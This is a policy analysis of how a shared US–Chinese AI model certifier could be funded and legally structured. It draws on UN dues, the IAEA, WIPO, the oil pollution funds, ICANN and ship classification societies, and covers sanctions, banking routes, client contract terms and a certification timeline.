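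According to law professor Konstantinos Magliveras's commentary on the agreement, members will pay the organisation annual contributions on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail (Magliveras, 2026). The organisation's council may also consider each member's level of development and capacity to pay. The organisation can accept money from companies and individuals if it approves each contribution and the money doesn't distort its purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects.

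Magliveras finds it unclear why China chose the postal model. Compared with the UN scale, the model narrows the gap between large and small payers. A state in the postal union's top class owes 50 units and one of the least developed countries can owe half a unit, a ratio of 100 to 1. Under the UN scale, the United States pays 22,000 times as much as the smallest contributors. States in the postal union also choose their own class, so China could decide how large a payer to be.

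WAICO shows that Beijing wants assessed contributions to be the basis of funding for an intergovernmental AI body but doesn't object to company money in itself. However, WAICO doesn't certify models, and a gift that its council must approve gives a company less influence than a fee the budget depends on. WAICO needs only three ratifications to begin work, so it could be operating long before anyone agrees on a shared certifier. Its members might then question paying dues to a second AI body.

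The UN's AI bodies have no separate budget assessed on member states. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support both "within existing resources". At a press conference, a journalist asked Guterres how an organisation that was running out of money would do that. According to the UN transcript, he answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding".

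This is a discouraging precedent for a certifier. Governments were willing to create the panel but not to raise their own dues for it, and a certifier's laboratory running thousands of chips would cost far more than a panel of scientists who write reports. Public funding also hasn't settled doubts about the panel's independence. According to a critique in Tech Policy Press, neither the panel's first report nor its founding documents explain how it will stay independent of industry or of the states that appoint its members.

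### What the largest members actually pay

States are legally obliged to pay their assessed contributions, but the UN has no way to collect them. At the end of September 2026, the United States owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The regular budget for the year is $3.45 billion.

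The regular-budget debt was $2.037 billion at the end of April, or 73 percent of everything members owed to that budget, according to Legis1's summary of a congressional research report. In August a congressional document showed that the administration planned to pay $725 million (The Jerusalem Post, *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*). The debt fell by almost exactly that amount between April and September, which suggests that the money arrived.

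One advantage of assessments over fees is that a state's unpaid dues remain a debt, which a later government may pay, whereas OpenAI would owe nothing for later years if it left the certifier. A member that owes the UN two full years of dues can also lose its vote in the General Assembly, so even a reluctant government has a reason to pay something. But if Washington didn't settle its debt until 2029, the certifier would still need another way to pay its testers in 2027.

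A government can also leave an organisation it helps fund. On 7 January 2026 Trump told US agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities. The United States left the WHO the same month. His budget request for 2026 would have ended funding for the UN regular budget and most UN bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). Congress cancelled some of the money but continued to fund other UN entities. A certifier funded by assessed contributions would need support from both the president and Congress every year.

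Existing US laws could block government contributions even if the president supports the certifier. Two laws from the 1990s bar American money from UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, did so in 2011 and immediately lost the American contribution, 22 percent of its budget. A certifier within the UN system could lose its American dues through a membership vote unrelated to AI. Congress has also capped the US share of peacekeeping at 25 percent since 1994, although the UN now assesses it at 26.15 percent. The difference adds to what the US owes the UN each year, and Congress could similarly cap payments to a certifier. Company fees avoid these laws because they don't come from the US Treasury.

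China pays its UN dues in full but late. The year's dues are payable in February, but at the end of September 2025 China still owed $192.4 million, according to the United Nations (2025). It paid the last of its dues on 29 October (Global Issues, *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen*, 2025). It was somewhat quicker in 2026, when it had paid its full share of more than $641 million by early September, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) attributes the delays largely to a wish for control over UN issues. China can still say that it meets its obligations, though the UN waits most of the year for the money.

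China may also resist a larger budget even if it supports assessments in principle. As its share of WHO dues rose from 15 to 20 percent, it resisted a plan to raise all members' contributions, according to Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

These payments left the UN close to running out of cash in 2026. In January Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that the regular budget would run out of cash after August unless more money came in (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). Members other than the two largest payers were also responsible. By 13 July only 120 of the 193 members had paid in full, and JURIST notes that 65 of those payments came at least thirty days late.

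The certifier would have the same problem on a smaller scale. It spends $100 million a year, or about $8.3 million a month. Suppose every other state pays on time, China pays in September and the United States pays in the autumn or later. Late American payment is likely even without a dispute, because Washington has deferred many of its dues since the Reagan years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The other 191 states' $58 million would last just under seven months:

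$58 million ÷ $8.33 million ≈ 7.0 months

The certifier would run out of money at the end of July, with 42 percent of its income still to come. The $30 million reserve, which could cover the loss of four clients, would also cover this gap as long as the late money arrived and refilled it. If the United States paid nothing, the reserve would shrink to $8 million by the end of the first year and run out in late August of the second.

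The certifier should avoid copying a UN rule that made the shortage worse. For decades, the UN had to credit unspent money to all its members at the end of each budget period, even those that hadn't paid. When dues arrived late, the UN spent less, then had to give back "savings" it had never received. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, so the UN returns only money it has. Without the change, Ramanathan said, it would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027.

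### Three bodies that combine state and company money or charge for inspections

International inspectors have dealt with some of these problems before, and they have divided the bill in different ways.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments don't divert material into weapons. Its member states pay for most of these inspections, known as safeguards, through assessed contributions based on the UN scale. The companies that run the reactors don't pay the agency. Many poorer members pay a reduced share of these costs, since they have little or no nuclear industry to inspect.

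The reduced share would answer Algeria's complaint, but the rest of the IAEA model suits AI less well. The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, largely because it wants inspectors in other countries. At an AI certifier, more than half the models tested would be American. Congress would pay a foreign body to examine companies that can afford to pay for themselves, and the main benefit to the United States would be the tests of Chinese models.

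The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) charges the inspected state for some inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that owns chemical weapons must normally pay both for destroying them and for the inspectors who check the work. All members share the cost of routine inspections at ordinary chemical plants according to the UN scale. The idea is that states creating an unusual danger should pay for the extra checking.

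If the AI certifier did the same, it would bill Washington for each American model and Beijing for each Chinese one. Late payment would be a risk here too. The OPCW ran short of cash around 2001 partly because it had to pay its inspectors long before countries with chemical weapons reimbursed it. Unlike those weapons, which governments owned, AI models belong to companies, so either government would probably pass the bill on to the developer. The payment would then be a company fee routed through a government office, which would make it easier for that government to delay.

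The International Seabed Authority, which controls exploration for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters, most closely resembles the certifier because companies pay it directly. A contractor pays a fee when it applies and an annual charge for the cost of supervising its contract. The members set the annual charge at $47,000 in 2013 and later raised it. They introduced it so that their own contributions would no longer subsidise the contractors. Assessed contributions still pay for most of the authority's administration.

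The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority, but the American defence company Lockheed Martin held exploration contracts with it through a British subsidiary, sponsored by the British government, until selling the subsidiary in 2023. Chinese contractors were paying the authority at the same time. Companies from both countries can therefore pay the same international body even when the United States isn't a member. However, the charges were tiny compared with a $12.5 million certification fee, and seabed exploration was much less politically sensitive than AI is now.

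The authority can also lose companies to governments that offer better terms. In April 2025 Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under US law. Days later the Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries had contracts with the authority, applied to the US government for permission to mine. An AI developer could leave a shared certifier just as quickly if the US government offered its own certificate on easier terms.

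The certifier could combine the seabed authority's charges with a reduced share for poorer states. In the worked example, its permanent costs come to $36 million a year and testing costs the other $64 million. Suppose states pay the first sum under the UN scale and developers pay the second through equal fees on 22 models, at about $2.9 million each:

| $ million | States' contributions | Companies' fees | Total |
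|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.9 | 34.9 | 42.8 |
| China | 7.2 | 23.3 | 30.5 |
| Everyone else | 20.9 | 5.8 | 26.7 |
| Total | 36.0 | 64.0 | 100.0 |

Neither country now supplies half the money. China's share is close to the 30 percent limit suggested earlier, but the American share is still well above it. If Congress refused to pay, the certifier would lose $7.9 million, less than it would lose if a single client left under the original plan. Writing the standard would depend on states, as the WHO's members wanted for health. Algeria's bill would fall to about $31,000.

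Combining company fees with state contributions would not protect the certifier if Washington or Beijing stopped both kinds of payment. It would also require separate negotiations with governments over the assessment scale and with companies over the fees. The split between the two sources depends on what a test costs. Curl assumed audit fees of about $200,000 from each of some 45 companies, which would raise only about $9 million. If developers refused to pay much more than that, states would have to fund nearly all the testing.

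### Which states would probably insist on assessments

Any conclusion about an AI certifier is an inference from what states have said and done elsewhere. G77 members without a frontier developer are the most likely to insist on assessed contributions, especially if the certifier sets a standard that they will later have to apply. Assessments cost them little and give them a claim to a vote. They would probably accept company fees for the tests themselves, since they would otherwise have to help pay for the testing.

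China would probably support contributions assessed on states. It has defended assessments at the UN, chosen them for its own AI organisation, and can usually expect more sympathy from a majority of states than from a board dominated by American companies. It is also willing to let that organisation take corporate money, which suggests it wouldn't reject a mixture of the two. But it might resist paying a fifth of a large testing budget if most of the models were American.

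European governments, Britain and Japan have called on other states to pay their UN dues, but they have less reason to demand state contributions for the certifier, because companies already pay private bodies to test many products sold in Europe, including some high-risk AI systems. These governments would more likely insist on a say over the standard than on a particular source of funding.

The present US administration would probably oppose assessments on states, since it has been cutting US commitments to international bodies and has rejected global governance of AI. It would find company fees easier to accept because they need no vote in Congress and give other governments no automatic claim to control the certifier.

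These preferences matter more if the certifier needs the states that hold them. A private association could start operating with only company fees, and governments outside the United States and China would have no formal way to object. But they could refuse to recognise its certificates. If India, Brazil and Indonesia all refused, the certificates would be worth much less abroad, and the eight client firms might then prefer to share control with states that paid assessed contributions.

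## Choosing the certifier's legal form and the route the money takes

The certifier would probably work best as a private Swiss association that sells testing as a service. It could start without a treaty, and American and Chinese companies already pay a private body in much the same way. A treaty would give it more legal protection, but sanctions have stopped payments to treaty bodies too. The founders should therefore put as much effort into the bank accounts and contracts as into the legal form.

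### A treaty body that lives on fees

WIPO, the UN agency for patents and trademarks, shows that companies from both countries can help fund a large institution. Its income for 2024 and 2025 combined was 976.4 million Swiss francs, according to WIPO (2026). Fees for international patent applications brought in 742.4 million of that, and member states contributed 36.5 million. In 2025 Chinese applicants filed 73,718 applications and American applicants 52,617, together about 46 percent of the world total, according to OBWB's *PCT Filings Continue to Rise in 2025*.

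Huawei was the largest filer, with 7,523 applications. Dividing WIPO's patent income by the number of applications gives a rough idea of what Huawei paid:

742.4 million francs ÷ 549,813 applications ≈ 1,350 francs each

7,523 × 1,350 francs ≈ 10.2 million francs

Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, yet each year it pays the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva about as much in patent filing fees as the certifier would charge one client. Applicants usually pay through their own country's patent office, which forwards the money, so a Chinese company can pay in yuan.

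If the certifier were a UN agency like WIPO, OFAC's usual licences for UN business would probably cover its official work. It would also have legal immunity in its host country. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US patent office stopped cooperating with its Russian counterpart, but the Treasury licensed American companies to keep paying for Russian patents because they need patents abroad.

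A bank may still block a UN agency's payment, though. In 2012 an American bank blocked a payment for computers that WIPO was sending to North Korea's patent office, and a congressional committee investigated the shipment.

WIPO also has an easier job than the certifier would. It processes patent applications, but national offices decide whether to grant them, so no government gives up a decision about its own market when its companies pay WIPO. A certifier would have to tell powerful companies that their models had failed. Creating a new treaty body would also require the agreement of a US administration that rejects global governance of AI.

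### A charge on companies fixed by treaty

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, based in London, pay for damage from tanker spills. Governments manage them, but oil companies provide the money. IOPC Funds (2025) explains that any company or other body receiving more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year must contribute. Governments report the tonnages and vote on the total to collect, and the director then invoices each company directly. The charge for the general fund due in March 2026 was:

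£8 million ÷ 1,445,223,684 tonnes ≈ £0.0055 per tonne

A refinery that received 10 million tonnes therefore owed about £55,000, plus its share of the charges for three spills. All charges due that month came to £34.5 million, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*.

A treaty could charge AI developers per model in the same way. Developers could no longer avoid the fee by leaving, and parliaments would not have to approve the money each year. By November 2025, the oil companies had paid 99.58 percent of everything the main fund had ever charged (IOPC Funds, 2025).

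But the United States and China have largely stayed out. The United States attends only as an observer, and China applies the treaty only in Hong Kong, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Hong Kong received 0.41 percent of the oil that counted towards the charge in 2024, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received in the calendar year 2024* (2026). The two countries each set up a national fund for oil spills instead. If neither would let an international body charge its oil companies, they are unlikely to let one charge their AI companies, whose products they treat as a matter of national security.

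The funds also show that a treaty doesn't ensure that banks will process payments. According to IOPC Funds' *The potential impact of sanctions on the international liability and compensation regime* (2026), the funds are not subject to sanctions law because they are intergovernmental. Yet when an Iranian company tried to pay its arrears in May 2023, banking sanctions stopped the transfer. The problem affected all the main fund's bank accounts, and by October 2025 the company owed £1,364,554, according to IOPC Funds' *Rapport sur les contributions* (2025). Russia, which owed the International Maritime Organization £370,000, likewise said sanctions made it impossible to transfer money to the agency's British accounts, Lloyd's List reported.

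Sanctions can block a certifier's work as well as its payments. After two tankers broke up in the Kerch Strait, TradeWinds reported the funds' director as saying that they couldn't send lawyers and experts to Russia to verify the losses. The certifier would have the same problem if its testers couldn't lawfully examine a client's model.

Some governments collect the charge from oil companies and then pay the fund themselves. In South Africa, the tax authority collects it, according to SARS's *International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund* (2026). If a Chinese ministry collected the certifier's four Chinese fees, a bank would have one payment to check instead of four. But one official could then hold back $50 million, so the certifier should invoice each company itself.

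### Private bodies that companies from both countries support

ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates without a treaty. It assumed $161.1 million in operating funds in its draft budget for the year from July 2026, according to Domain Incite, and raised the forecast in April. Most of the money comes from companies that run domain endings such as .com or sell domain names. Under their contracts, these companies owe fixed fees, accreditation fees and charges that vary with the number of transactions, according to BTW Media.

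Two of the certifier's eight clients already pay ICANN. Google runs several domain endings, including .app, and Alibaba's cloud business is an accredited seller of domain names. Both must pay to stay in the domain business, which gives ICANN leverage that a voluntary certifier would lack.

ICANN has been through several political disputes. For years China and other countries objected to the US government's oversight of ICANN's central functions. That oversight ended in 2016. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to shut down Russia's domain endings. ICANN refused within days, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone.

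ICANN doesn't take sides, but because it is an American organisation, US sanctions law still requires it to get an OFAC licence before contracting with a sanctioned company. In 2018, a working group of companies, governments and users recommended that ICANN apply for such licences on behalf of otherwise qualified domain-name sellers, and its board accepted this the following year. The certifier could likewise promise to apply for licences on behalf of otherwise qualified AI firms.

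The World Digital Technology Academy, which opened in Geneva in 2023, works in a field closer to the certifier's, but it writes standards and doesn't depend on testing fees. Experts from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia worked with experts from Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek on two of its AI security standards, according to AntTech's *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI and Large Language Model Safety*. iFlytek was already on the Entity List. Meta joined Google, Microsoft and three Chinese companies on a later standard for AI supply chains, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. TechNode Global's *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* (2025) reported that the academy added a standard for testing AI agents in July 2025.

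The academy's work is evidence that American and Chinese companies will write AI security standards together in Geneva. It is weaker evidence that they would jointly pay a certifier, because public accounts of these projects don't explain who funds the academy, and lending it a few experts costs far less than $12.5 million. The certifier would also have to refuse to certify some of its clients, which publishing a standard doesn't require.

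A private body needs no ratification, gives no government a vote, and can charge an ordinary fee for its services. Its founders are still subject to every sanctions rule and export control, and officials can still pressure the companies that pay it.

### National certifiers that accept each other's results

The fourth arrangement removes most of the shared payment. American and Chinese developers would each pay a certifier from their own country, and the two certifiers would accept each other's results.

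Shipping already works roughly like this. Classification societies inspect ships against technical rules, and insurers and ports rely on their certificates. The American society ABS and the China Classification Society both belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which agrees minimum rules for its members. Shipowners pay the societies, which fund IACS. The association's income is small compared with theirs, though it doesn't publicise a current figure.

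On 11 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, IACS removed the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping. In a statement reproduced in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register’s membership of IACS* (2022), IACS explained that it was legally based in Britain, that it had taken legal advice on British sanctions, and that its charter required at least 75 percent of members to agree. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping called the decision illegitimate and contrary to the charter in *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022).

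Three days later ABS (2022) withdrew its services from Russian ships and companies, citing US sanctions law. ABS dropped its own Russian clients, while the association's vote affected every shipowner who relied on the Russian society. Lloyd's List expected the vote to make insurance harder to keep for Russian-controlled shipping in general. An AI scheme would carry the same risk, because if it removed the Chinese certifier over one developer's military work, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba would all lose recognition abroad on the same day.

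IACS could continue with eleven members, but an AI scheme with only one American and one Chinese certifier would end as soon as either left. The scheme would therefore need certifiers from other countries, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, from the start.

IECEE, a certification scheme for electrical products, has avoided such a break between the United States and China. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body in Geneva, runs it, and certifiers from more than fifty countries take part. If a company in Shenzhen makes a kettle, a Chinese laboratory tests it against the international standard and a Chinese certifier issues a test certificate. An American certifier can then accept those results, check the points where American requirements differ, and add its own mark without repeating every test. The participating bodies pay dues to the scheme, while the manufacturer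 pays the certifiers it uses. Current figures for the scheme's own income are hard to find. American and Chinese certifiers have kept using it throughout recent trade disputes, probably because products such as kettles pose no threat to national security and both countries' manufacturers save money.

For AI firms, this arrangement would remove several legal obstacles. Alibaba would pay in yuan, its weights could stay in China, and no foreign certifier would need Chinese approval to inspect Alibaba's offices. If OFAC sanctioned Moonshot, the Chinese certifier could finish the test and keep the fee.

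If the US and China each had their own certifier, Washington might not accept the Chinese certifier's results. The FCC has already stopped recognising some Chinese-controlled laboratories that test much simpler products. The two certifiers would also have to run equally difficult secret tests, and US export rules might prevent the American one from sharing its most dangerous questions.

### Whether mutual recognition gives up the shared judge

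Critics can argue that this arrangement avoids shared payment but gives up the comparison between models that the payment was meant to buy. A buyer in Brazil who wants to know whether a Chinese model is as safe as an American one can't learn this from two certificates if each country's certifier has judged only its own companies. Each certifier would also have a reason to be lenient, since failing a model would hurt a national champion and help its foreign rivals.

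Existing schemes deal with this by checking the certifiers. Outside auditors examine the quality systems of IACS members, and experts from other countries assess laboratories in the IECEE scheme. That works reasonably well when a test gives much the same result wherever it takes place, such as a test of whether a kettle overheats. The results of attacking an AI model depend much more on the testers' skill and persistence, so a certifier could follow every procedure and still miss a serious weakness.

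AI certifiers would therefore need someone to repeat some of their tests. In the worked example, testing costs $64 million a year. If the eight clients submit 20 models, each test costs $3.2 million. Suppose a joint team in Geneva repeats two of them and runs a small office for $3.6 million:

2 × $3.2 million + $3.6 million = $10 million

The American and Chinese certifiers would each pay $5 million of this. The objection is therefore partly right, because mutual recognition cuts China's payment to Geneva from $50 million to $5 million. But a mutual recognition scheme worth having still needs a shared judge and shared money.

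The joint team would have less authority, because it could expose a bad certificate but not withdraw it. If it found that the Chinese certifier had passed a dangerous model, the American certifier could stop recognising that certificate, and Beijing could retaliate against an American certificate. The team could also repeat the wrong tests, since it would sample only two models and leave 18 unchecked.

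Both certifiers would have to trust the methods the joint team used, and that trust doesn't exist yet. One step that Shih and colleagues discuss is jointly trusted research on verification methods. A shared certifier could help build that trust, because staff of both nationalities would follow the same instructions and see where they disagreed.

A private association therefore looks like the best form to start with, with mutual recognition as the fallback if either government stops the payments. From the first year, the certifier should publish its methods and train testers from national bodies so that those bodies could take over the tests. If governments later came to rely on the certificates, they could negotiate a treaty for a certifier that was already working.

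### Host country, members and banks

London would be a risky host after what happened to the Russian ship inspectors. Singapore is more neutral between Washington and Beijing, but exporting advanced chips there now requires a US licence. Hong Kong is subject to the same US chip rules as mainland China, and American companies would regard a certifier there as Chinese.

Switzerland is better, though less neutral than its reputation. It adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia four days after the 2022 invasion and could follow the EU again if it sanctioned a Chinese developer. But Swiss criminal law forbids anyone to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. An American agency would therefore need permission to send investigators to Geneva to collect Alibaba's files, as would a Chinese ministry seeking Google's.

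The Swiss government can also grant privileges to international bodies not created by treaty, as it did for the vaccine fund Gavi. The certifier could apply for these privileges once it had a track record. They might protect its files and staff within Switzerland, but they wouldn't bind an American bank.

A Swiss association is quick to set up because it exists as soon as its founders adopt written statutes that show they intend to form one. If it runs a business, it must also enter the commercial register. Members normally have equal votes, so the eight developers should be clients, not members. Universities, testing experts and standards bodies from several countries could be the members and choose the board.

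Chinese clients should pay in Swiss francs, which Swiss banks can settle among themselves without an American bank. American clients could pay in dollars, which the certifier would use for expenses billed in dollars, such as cloud computing. The certifier should keep the two groups' money at different banks, so that it still has access to the rest of its money if one bank closes its account.

Avoiding dollars reduces the risk but does not remove it. The oil funds charge in pounds, and the Iranian payment still failed. Swiss banks need access to the American market and may refuse business that could endanger it. The certifier should therefore describe all its clients to both banks before opening the accounts, because an arrangement that one bank discovers later will look like evasion even if every payment was lawful.

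If all these channels failed, the certifier might look for a UN agency to transfer the money. According to IOPC Funds, Iran has asked the oil funds to consider paying through the UN Development Programme, which has accounts in Iran. It would be unwise to rely on this, because the programme exists to help poorer countries and collecting fees from AI companies has little to do with that work.

### Separate accounts and testing teams

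The certifier could divide its money as the oil funds do. They keep a separate fund for each large spill, charge companies according to how much oil each received in the year before the spill, and return whatever is left. After the *Erika* spill off France in 1999, for example, companies paid in £118 million and later got £51.2 million back, according to IOPC Funds.

The certifier could split each $12.5 million fee between a common account and an account for that client:

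$4.5 million for shared costs + $8 million for the client's own tests = $12.5 million

The certifier would never spend one client's testing money on another client's model. If a client were later added to the SDN List, the common account would be the only possible reason to ask whether Google had helped pay for that client's tests.

Separate accounts also show how equal fees can make one country's companies subsidise the other's. Suppose the American clients submit three models each and the Chinese clients two. At $3.2 million a test, an American client uses $9.6 million of testing and a Chinese client $6.4 million. If each has paid $8 million, the Chinese companies are subsidising their American rivals by $6.4 million a year, and Beijing would quickly point this out. The certifier could treat the $8 million as a deposit and settle the difference in December, when each American client would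 owe another $1.6 million and each Chinese client would get $1.6 million back.

All clients should pay for the whole year in January, so that few payments remain for a government to stop or a court to freeze.

Testing teams need some separation too. The certifier's American employees would have to stop working for a Chinese client as soon as OFAC sanctioned it. If they made up half of every team, the tests of all four Chinese clients would depend on them. The certifier could instead assign people who are not US persons to test the Chinese models, and keep American managers out of decisions about those clients. It should do this before any client faces sanctions, because an American who rearranges the work to get around a new sanction may be breaking the law.

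If one team tests only Chinese models and the other only American ones, one team may gradually become stricter than the other. A small third team of, say, Swiss, Indian and Brazilian testers could repeat a sample of each team's tests. The panel that decides on certificates should also read both teams' reports in the same format, with developers' names removed where possible.

### Contract terms for a sanctioned client

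IACS had to decide what to do about its Russian member in the middle of a war, and the member disputed its right to act. The certifier should settle the rules while all eight clients still want the same protection. Its contracts could include these terms:

- The certifier suspends a client when it can no longer lawfully or practically finish the client's test. Lawyers outside the certifier decide whether that has happened, and the other clients have no vote.
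- The certifier applies for any licence that would let it finish the test or return the money, as ICANN has agreed to do for domain sellers.
- A client whose payment a bank has blocked doesn't count as a defaulter if it can prove that it tried to pay. The oil funds stopped charging the Iranian company interest after its failed attempt, and still cover spills in Iran, according to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*.
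- Unspent testing money stays in the client's own account until the certifier can lawfully return it.
- Certificates issued before the suspension remain valid until they expire or the developer changes the model.
- The certifier may raise fees with inflation but may not charge the other clients more in the same year to replace a suspended client's fee.

The inflation clause has a precedent at ICANN, which raised by 3 percent the fees it charges companies that run domain endings, under a contract that left the increase to its discretion (ICANN, 2025).

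The term on old certificates is the most open to dispute. An AI certificate is useful largely because of continuous monitoring, and the certifier's American staff couldn't monitor a sanctioned client's model. The certifier could publish the date monitoring stopped and let buyers judge the certificate.

Suppose OFAC puts Moonshot on the SDN List in March, when the certifier has spent $3 million of Moonshot's $8 million in testing money. The other $5 million stays in Moonshot's account in Switzerland while the certifier applies for a licence to return it. Tests for the other seven clients continue, because their money was never in that account. Moonshot might still sue in China, but it would have a harder time claiming that the certifier had profited from the sanctions.

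### From invoice to certificate

The table marks each point where the certifier or a client would need a licence or approval under the rules in force in early December 2026, or under China's proposed controls on AI exports.

| Step | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract | None | None | None, but the certifier should first get BIS's written opinion on the standards exception |
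| Pay the fee | None | No approval, but a tax filing and a bank check | No approval, but a tax filing and a bank check |
| Give access to the model | None for remote access | None for published weights or access through an API. Registration with MOFCOM to send listed technology abroad, and a licence if China adopts its proposal | As for the other Chinese clients |
| Run the tests | None for routine tests | BIS licence if the client or Chinese staff would see controlled material, or if the data centre exceeds the chip limit | As for the other Chinese clients, and for any American material outside the standards exception |
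| Receive the report | None for routine findings | None for routine findings | BIS licence for American material outside the standards exception |
| Receive the certificate | None | None if the certifier works only outside China | None if the certifier works only outside China |

In November the certifier searches the American, Chinese, Swiss and EU sanctions lists and collects each client's ownership records. All eight clients sign the same contract. Google and OpenAI want written promises that the certifier won't lobby in Washington or use Alibaba's Qwen to test their models, and the certifier makes the same promises to every client.

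The certifier sends the invoices at the start of January. The American clients pay within days. The Chinese clients' money arrives later in the month because their tax filings and bank checks take longer. The contract states the price before Chinese tax, so the certifier receives the full $12.5 million from each client. By the end of January it has $36 million in the common account and $64 million in the eight client accounts.

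The American clients keep their models on their own servers, and testers in Geneva access them over the internet. This requires no export licence, but the US government could stop it with a directive like the one it sent Anthropic in June. DeepSeek has submitted a model with published weights, so the certifier downloads it and starts work the same day.

Alibaba has submitted an unpublished model with more than 2 trillion parameters. If China has adopted its proposed controls by then, sending the weights to Geneva requires a MOFCOM licence, which can take nine weeks. A full test takes six weeks in this example and the panel's decision another two. Google therefore gets its certificate after eight weeks and Alibaba after 17. The certifier can shorten the wait by doing the routine tests through Alibaba's API while MOFCOM considers the application. If only three weeks of secret tests remain when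 the weights arrive, Alibaba gets its decision after 14 weeks:

9 weeks for the licence + 3 for the secret tests + 2 for the panel = 14 weeks

That is still six weeks longer than Google waits, and a delay that long can decide which model customers choose. Alibaba could complain of unfair treatment even though its own government caused the delay. The certifier should publish how long each stage took and, if the authorities allow it, let any client apply for a licence before its model is finished.

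The secret tests could also be unfair to the Chinese developers. The certifier runs the Chinese models on its own computers, so their developers never see the questions, but Google receives every question on its own servers and could train its next model on them. The certifier would have to retire any questions it had sent to a developer's servers and write new ones of equal difficulty for the next test. The American clients could instead put their models on sealed computers in Geneva, but few would risk losing the weights.

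Chip limits also affect the schedule. A 2-trillion-parameter model needs about 32 H100 chips per copy, so the certifier can run about 23 copies before it reaches the US licence threshold. It therefore tests the largest Chinese models one at a time and chooses a data centre with no other Chinese customers.

Staff in Geneva write the reports. Zhipu's report lists the requirements its model failed and gives the evidence. It includes no American technical material beyond what the standards exception covers. If the certifier finds an attack that works on several clients' models, it warns them all at the same time, so that the Chinese industry ministry doesn't learn of it before the other developers do.

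Suppose the panel then passes seven clients' models and refuses one of Zhipu's. Zhipu can fix the model and pay for another test, but the certifier does not advise it on the fix. Neither government has to approve or recognise the seven certificates. In December the certifier settles the testing accounts, checks the sanctions lists again before sending any refunds, and asks the clients whether they will pay for another year.
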